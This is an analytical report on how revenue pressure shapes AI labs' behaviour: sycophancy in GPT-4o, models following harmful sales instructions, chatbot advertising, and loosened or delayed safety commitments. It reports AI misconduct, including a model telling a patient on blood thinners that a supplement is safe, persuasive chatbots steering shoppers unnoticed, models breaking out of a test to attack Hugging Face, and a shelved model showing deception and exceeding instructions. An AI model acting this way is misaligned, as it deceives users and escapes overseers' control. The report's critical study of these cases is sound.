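In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. These later measures address the failure more directly, because a flattered user may stay satisfied for months, so rewarding long-term satisfaction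 could reward sycophancy too.

This is unusually good evidence that usage data influenced a model, because the company and its employees agree on how the decision was made. It is weaker evidence that revenue did. Neither account mentions a sales goal, most users paid nothing, and ChatGPT didn't yet carry advertising, which would later give OpenAI a more direct interest in longer use. Each return visit by a free user cost the company money, but OpenAI was recruiting subscribers from those users and using their numbers to raise money. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, recalled that when he began tracking usage in early 2023, researchers objected and asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

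### From "code orange" to "code red"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "code orange". He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

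The reporting includes a numerical target and an insider's complaint about the safer model's appeal. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let users choose among several personalities. The reporting doesn't show that the target caused the change. Users had been asking for a warmer chatbot since August, and letting adults choose a tone is easier to defend than giving everyone the same flattering chatbot.

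Altman's "code red" followed on 1 December. In his memo, he asked for improvements in ChatGPT's personalization, speed, reliability and range of answers, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. The company temporarily moved staff and held daily calls. It also delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). By delaying advertising, the company put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of immediate revenue.

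Altman's memo also told staff to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals", Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. This kind of data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects. Using these signals had also given daily use "a 'wow' bump", according to someone who worked on GPT-4o. Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers, as Tangermann notes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. A lab that wants to top this ranking gains by training its models to give the answers people pick.

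The push brought less growth than OpenAI wanted. ChatGPT missed the company's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By August, Altman had told TIME that the company had also fallen behind on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). User feedback could hardly have made up for that lag, because it adjusts a model only after pretraining.

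Andrea Vallone, the head of model policy research, left for Anthropic the month after the code red. The Irish Times counted her among the senior staff who left over the shift towards ChatGPT, but its evidence about her is thin. It relied on the two unnamed people who called her task "impossible", and she didn't respond to the newspaper. Their description is at least plausible, since the company was trying to make ChatGPT more personal while she was supposed to limit the harm from people's attachment to it. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so her move isn't evidence that she objected to commercial labs in general.

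### Instructions to sell

User ratings affect a model during training. Businesses that build products on a finished model can also push it towards sales by giving it written instructions. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how eight models behaved when such instructions conflicted with a customer's safety.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, including one about a supplement shop whose most profitable products were also the riskiest. They ran each scenario with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral ones to an order to treat revenue as "the only metric" and leave out any caveat that might discourage a purchase. One AI model played the customer. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation from 1 (protecting the user) to 10 (complying fully with the harmful instructions). The researchers called a score of 7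 or more a catastrophic failure.

| Model | Catastrophic failures under the strongest pressure, healthcare | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

In one conversation, Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. The "red line" in the title is the point at which a model should refuse because the possible harm is too great. The researchers found no sign of one. Five models complied more, on average, when the possible consequences were more serious, and the other three showed no significant relationship between severity and compliance.

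Claude Opus 4.5 judged a test in which it came first, which is a reason to suspect bias. Petrova and Burden checked this by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both favoured Claude models by about the same margin as Claude did. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's. The exact rates are less reliable, because Petrova and Burden put the number of catastrophic conversations at over 350 in one place and 500 in another, and the scenarios were simulations designed to provoke failures. Sales pressure also doesn't explain every failure. In one of the worst examples, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old deceive their parents about a trip to Syria while under neutral instructions.

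The experiment tests how models respond to commercial instructions and provides no evidence about the motives of the labs that trained them. Two companies with large businesses to protect made the safest models in the test, so selling to businesses evidently doesn't prevent a lab from training a model to resist a harmful sales pitch. It may even encourage such training, because few businesses want a shop assistant that endangers their customers.

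### What labs learned from their users

OpenAI defends releasing products early by arguing that users find problems its own tests miss. The GPT-4o update partly supports this, since the public recognized within two days a fault that the company's formal tests had missed. OpenAI also said it had only recently seen how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it would make this use a larger part of its safety work.

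Some of the resulting research would have been impossible without a widely used product. After the launch of a more humanlike voice mode in 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The voice made no difference on average, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations aren't causal, and lonely people may use chatbots more. In another analysis, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

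The work also improved the models. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Like Character.AI's protections for teenagers, this is safety research on the harms of an existing product. Some of it should carry over to more capable systems, because a model that tells people what they want to hear is hard to supervise however capable it is.

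OpenAI had reason to know of the danger before it had hundreds of millions of users. In 2020, its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and over what happened when vulnerable people came to depend on them. In 2021, a researcher described the risk of sycophantic models. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

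Learning from live users also means that some are hurt before the company finds the problem. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In March 2025, when Altman received the first strange emails from users, the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of distress. It has since begun to look for distress, but the small team that reads the most disturbing conversations can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

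## Advertising in chatbots

Only about 4 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, a reported 35 million people, subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans in October 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the users who pay little or nothing.

### From "last resort" to a $3 billion run rate

Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI in May 2024, according to WindPress' *AI enters the auction* (2026). That year he also called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects his change of mind to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. When OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its applications business in 2025, many people already assumed she would introduce ads as she had at Facebook and Instacart, according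 to a16z's *Putting ads in AI* (2026).

OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing in the United States on 9 February. The advertising run rate reached $100 million in March and $1 billion on 31 August, when the company's total was above $40 billion. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in early December that it had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's total run rate was then about $50 billion, some 20 percent below its internal expectations. Advertising's share of the total had therefore grown from about 2.5 to 6 percent since August, though the holiday peak inflates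 the second figure.

OpenAI is aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). It has already met the first target if the target refers to run rate, which has passed $2.5 billion. EMARKETER's analyst Nate Elliot took the target to mean money received during the year, and in August he called that "all but impossible". He was probably right, since OpenAI will take in only about $0.9 billion in 2026 if the run rate rose evenly between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion through December.

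The 2030 target of $100 billion is twice OpenAI's present revenue from all sources. It is also more than 18 times what EMARKETER expects advertisers to spend on chatbots in the United States that year, although OpenAI sells ads worldwide. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). At that number of users, the December run rate is about $2.50 per user a year, and the target would require about $83. At $4 a click, the average user would have to click about 21 ads a year, up from less than one.

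### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. Subscribers to more expensive plans don't see ads, and neither do users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

At first, the system matched ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. Someone looking up recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses both to find possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the conversation and proposes candidates.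 After checks on relevance, policy and the advertiser's budget, an auction picks the ad and sets its price.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes an auction that considers relevance as well as money and charges the winner a price that depends on the runner-up. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but in the usual version each bid is multiplied by a relevance score. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 for a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.5, while a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The grocer wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50, the bid at which its score would equal the meal-kit company's. An advertiser with a poorly suited ad can still win, but it has to pay much more.

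The ad appears below the answer with a label, and a second model writes a neutral introduction to it. The models and code that handle advertising are separate from those that generate answers. The conversation influences the ad, which isn't supposed to affect the answers. This separation makes it hard for an advertiser to alter a particular answer. It wouldn't prevent OpenAI from training the answering model in ways that happened to suit advertisers, so users have to rely on the company's rules to prevent that.

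OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertising. Ads don't influence answers, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never conversations or personal details. Ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. Users can see why they got an ad, delete their advertising data and turn off personalization. In January OpenAI also promised to put "user trust and user experience over revenue", as quoted in The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*, and said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI could still pursue more daily users, its "code orange" goal, because that last promise covers only time spent.

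### Changes so far

Advertising has given OpenAI's engineers new things to predict, such as whether people will click on an ad or buy something afterward. Advertisers initially paid for views. By May they could pay for clicks instead, and OpenAI had introduced tools that record what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up (OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026)). It said this information would help it choose more relevant ads. By the end of August, most campaigns either used per-click pricing or aimed for a particular outcome, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The advertising system thus learns from purchases much as the chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings, but purchases are more closely tied to revenue.

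The format has changed quickly too. In the spring, ads consisted of a small logo with some text under an answer, and OpenAI's advertising executives said the user's experience came before advertisers' returns, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. Advertisers wanted more, and in late August some agencies complained publicly that ChatGPT ads weren't performing (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and open when a user clicks its ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. None of these formats breaks the published rules.

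It is much harder to show that advertising has changed research outside the advertising business. OpenAI has built at least two specialized models for ads, which must have taken staff and compute, but it hasn't disclosed how much or where they came from. Work on personalization now also serves ads, which can draw on a user's past chats and memory. But OpenAI postponed advertising in the "code red" memo while still seeking better personalization, so ads can't be the only reason for that work. A business that brings in 6 percent of revenue is unlikely to determine what a lab's most senior researchers study, though that could change if advertising revenue approached $100 billion.

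### Will ads make people stay longer?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI on the day the test began, after two years of research on how the company built and priced its models. In a guest essay for The New York Times, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, she wrote that she didn't consider ads immoral and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules. She worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override those rules. She argued that Facebook had also promised users control over their data early on and weakened those promises over time.

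She also objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Ads based on that record could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI's exclusion of sensitive topics partly addresses this concern, but a person's past chats may reveal a weakness even when the current conversation is about shoes.

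Hitzig's essay is mainly a prediction, though it is also evidence about incentives from someone who knew the company. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. The company didn't publish the measures, and six weeks of a small test could hardly have revealed the slow erosion she described.

Longer conversations would give OpenAI more places to put ads, but for now it can't sell all the places it has. In November it signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. It can therefore raise advertising revenue by finding more buyers or choosing better ads, without keeping anyone online longer. That will stop being true if demand catches up. Even then, the effect of advertising would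 be difficult to separate from older pressures, because OpenAI was already rewarding and tracking return visits before it sold ads.

### Experiments on ads inside answers

The other common prediction is that answers will come to favour advertisers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what would happen if they did. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, and later let them keep it or exchange it for $1. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but didn't tell most participants. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

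Detection accuracy in the table is the share of books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
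| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20 percent. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference as long as the chatbot described the books neutrally. The effect came from the model's own sales talk, which worked about equally well with all five models. The labels and warning lowered the figure by less than 6 points, which could have been chance.

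These results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of answers, but also show how much revenue the decision may cost. An advertiser that paid for each sponsored book chosen would have owed about 2.3 times as much when the chatbot was persuasive as when it was neutral. Any lab that is short of its sales target could have its chatbot persuade users to choose sponsored products, and most of them wouldn't notice.

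Sponsored Agents more closely resemble the experiment's persuasive chatbot with labels. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that they are clearly labeled and run separately from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. Users also have to click an ad first, which nobody in the experiment did. Still, a business that pays for an agent presumably wants it to sell, and the experiment gives little reason to think a label will protect people once the conversation has started.

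The harm to participants was modest. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. But keeping a book cost them only that dollar. People spending their own money on a larger purchase, such as a mattress, might resist persuasion more, or might lose more if persuaded.

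Users may have some defence against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier set of experiments on these recommendations with ten open models and two from OpenAI, running each experiment 100 times per model, and got a similar central result. It then tried four instructions that a user could add to a question. Asking for a table, which took about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models, probably because a table puts the price and features of every option side by side. However, few people will ask for one if they don't suspect that the recommendations are sponsored.

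### Do ads pay for free access?

OpenAI justifies advertising by appealing to its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Simo made that connection when she announced the ads, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, and OpenAI says ads help it offer better free and low-cost versions. The venture capital firm a16z, an OpenAI investor, likewise argues that ads are the best way to bring an internet service to as many people as possible. This argument has considerable merit, since someone who can't afford $20 a month is probably better off with a good chatbot that shows ads than with a poor one that doesn't.

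So far, ads pay for only a small part of free access. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to serving users, as in 2025, the December advertising run rate would cover about an eighth of that cost. Investors and paying customers still cover most of the rest, as they did for the three years when ChatGPT was free without ads. Hitzig proposed extending that kind of subsidy by having businesses that profit from AI help pay for everyone else's use. She also suggested giving an independent body binding control over how companies use conversations for advertising. Either proposal would cost OpenAI money or limit its freedom while it is missing its sales goals.

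### What rivals have decided

Anthropic promised in February 2026, in the post *Claude is a space to think*, that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that even ads clearly separated from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to prolong conversations, when the most useful one might be short. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertisers can look into the causes, while one with advertisers also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic made the same point more bluntly in Super Bowl commercials that showed chatbots interrupting personal advice with sales pitches. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI's rules forbid that kind of ad, and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

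Anthropic's argument about incentives is sound, but keeping its promise costs it relatively little because most of its revenue comes from businesses and it has far fewer free users to support. It also allowed for a change of policy, saying that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. It already showed ads in the AI-written summaries above its search results, and its advertising business brings in $265 billion a year, so it could afford to keep Gemini ad-free. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chatbot can serve advertisers without displaying ads itself. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI), would show paid suggestions alongside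 its answers, and that the money would help pay for the company's chips.

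## Release dates and safety commitments

A safety framework's rules on tests and safeguards can block an entire launch, whereas OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers costs it a little revenue in many conversations. A lab that is behind on its sales has the most reason to bend the safety rules in the last weeks before a release.

### How a framework works

The rules are based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm. The lab tests each new model against it. If the model has reached the threshold, the lab must add specific safeguards, and its leaders then decide whether these are good enough to go ahead.

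In August 2026 OpenAI went through this process with a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework if it can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might qualify. It began monitoring all use of the model with tools, and kept many experiments on hold until it could move them to more isolated computers. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after deciding that the model might qualify. The release was at first only to businesses, so that they could fix their own weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

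Pressure to meet a launch date can affect any step of this process. Managers can word the threshold so that the model falls just short of it, give testers too little time to find out what the model can do, or treat a half-finished safeguard as finished. Executives who are also responsible for revenue usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.

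### Less time for testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said the week had been enough time to complete the tests, but this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful.

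The Wall Street Journal later reported that testers had nine days and worked up to 20 hours a day. It also reported that a later analysis put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI's published report rated persuasion as a "medium" risk, a level at which its rules allowed release. The accounts agree that OpenAI set the release date first and testers had to work within it. They don't mention a sales target, and a lab might want to upstage Google for prestige as well as for customers.

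In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now often had only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Some people testing the next model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is partly convincing, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and the company no longer had to invent its methods from scratch. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests check for problems that someone has already thought of, and OpenAI's missed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update later that April.

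Labs have also released models before publishing the reports that describe their safety tests.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |

Google called its first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a safety report. When a report comes out after release, outsiders can't point out gaps in the tests until the public is already using the model, even if the lab tested the model before release.

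The most direct evidence that a schedule overrode a safety concern comes from 2026. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report based on the emails and carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every such concern seriously and has since slowed some of its work (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

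These emails nearly meet the test for a change driven by revenue, because the executives gave the release date as their reason. However, the executives didn't say why the date mattered. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. Competition for technical leadership could have produced the same reply at a lab that sold nothing.

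### Rewritten commitments

A lab that can't meet one of its own rules can also change the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have each revised important ones.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release of dangerous models | Release only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower (December 2023) | Release a model with "High" capability once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, with an exception for rivals' conduct (April 2025) |
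| OpenAI, mass persuasion | One of four risks that the framework covers | Outside the framework |
| Anthropic, further training | Pause if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities (September 2023) | Delay if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe (February 2026) |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapons | Applies to AI that can "significantly help" an attacker | Applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise (by August 2026) |

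OpenAI's exception applies when another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections. "We may adjust our requirements", the company wrote (Fortune, 2025). It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its own policy six months earlier.

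One argument for such a clause is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, a lab that keeps its strictest safeguards loses customers without protecting anyone. But if every lab has such a clause, a single reckless release can loosen all their rules. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, saw the new framework as part of an accelerating race to the bottom. A week before OpenAI published the framework, 12 former employees had told a court that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

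Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy went further. The policy had been the best-known promise by any lab to stop if necessary. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. Its condition for a delay is so narrow that a lab in second place would never have to delay, however dangerous it thought its models were.

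Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone, and he denied that the company had given in to market pressure. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company can't meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR worried that without fixed thresholds for action, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would prompt a response. Another objection is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and its promise to stop was meaningful because keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

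The revision came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors. No document or insider account links the two, so it remains unproven that revenue influenced the decision. The evidence is somewhat stronger for an earlier, smaller change. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard the model would soon have to meet. The company may have had a technical reason for this change too, but the launch would at least explain the timing.

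The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new weapons threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic could argue that the new wording is more precise, since a good library also helps an attacker, but a threshold that rises as models approach it can't stop a release.

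### Does it help to act alone?

Commercial pressure can lead a lab to carry on, but so can the belief that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Even a charity with no customers could conclude that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this as a collective action problem, in which all labs would be better off cooperating but each expects to lose by going first.

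The strength of the argument depends on the source of the danger. If five labs each had a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with their own models, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 9.6 percent. If one lab stopped, it would fall to 7.8 percent, a substantial improvement for one company to make. But if the danger is that a certain ability will exist at all, stopping only delays it until the next lab catches up. It could even make things worse if the lab that stops was the most careful of the five.

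The two motives would also lead to different behaviour. A lab that worries only that acting alone is futile should keep any precaution that works without its rivals' help, such as preventing its own agents from attacking other companies. It should also welcome a slowdown that binds everyone, even though its sales would fall. A lab under commercial pressure would tend to neglect such precautions and resist a binding slowdown.

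OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want a joint slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. Mowshowitz criticizes the prospectus for playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

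The labs have given up little for these positions so far, because nobody has imposed a joint slowdown. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking might even benefit the leading labs commercially. The labs also face a legal obstacle unrelated to their own sales, since competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. Felstead points out that fear of an investigation can deter them even from agreements the law would allow. He suggests legal protection for several kinds of cooperation, including an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

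### Releases that labs restricted or cancelled

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The Next Web credits this programme, Project Glasswing, with finding 10,000 critical flaws in a month. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model showed a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

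Anthropic therefore kept its best product off the open market for about two months. It hasn't said what this cost. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter, and because it had more demand than it could serve, it could earn money by using the chips that weren't running Mythos for other models. The restriction also brought publicity for the model's capabilities. These advantages probably offset only part of the sacrifice, since a rival could have used those two months to launch something similar.

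OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no date for resuming. Its new monitoring system uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power for research or customers.

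OpenAI did this alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were then preparing to go public.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. This was a failure in alignment, unlike the hacking danger. On the same day OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

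The decision is fairly strong evidence that a safety test can override a launch date. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and trying to raise more, and customers would presumably have paid for the finished model. The choice was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and because a second incident so soon after Hugging Face could have been far more expensive than a delay. Business customers also have little use for an agent that deceives them. OpenAI lost only weeks, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Nobody has shown how much the cancellation contributed to the company's shortfall in sales that autumn.

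In each of these cases, a lab acted without waiting for its rivals because the danger came from its own model or computers. The claim that acting alone achieves nothing is weak in such cases. It was meant for a company that stops by itself because AI as a whole is advancing too fast, which neither company has done yet.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's revised policy relies heavily on its risk reports being accurate. In the report it published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges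 with a Claude model and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said that finding this gap made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. The Next Web did not link it to a deadline or a sales goal, and the failure may have been ordinary carelessness. Anthropic missed the problem in its first risk report, in February, and has since corrected that report's conclusion as well.

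METR examined the misalignment section of the August report and published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

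METR's main reason for reassurance will weaken with each more capable model, and the company plans to sell a new one every few months. The review provides no evidence that commercial pressure caused the shortcomings. Detecting a model that hides its aims is an unsolved research problem, and even a lab with unlimited time might fail at it.

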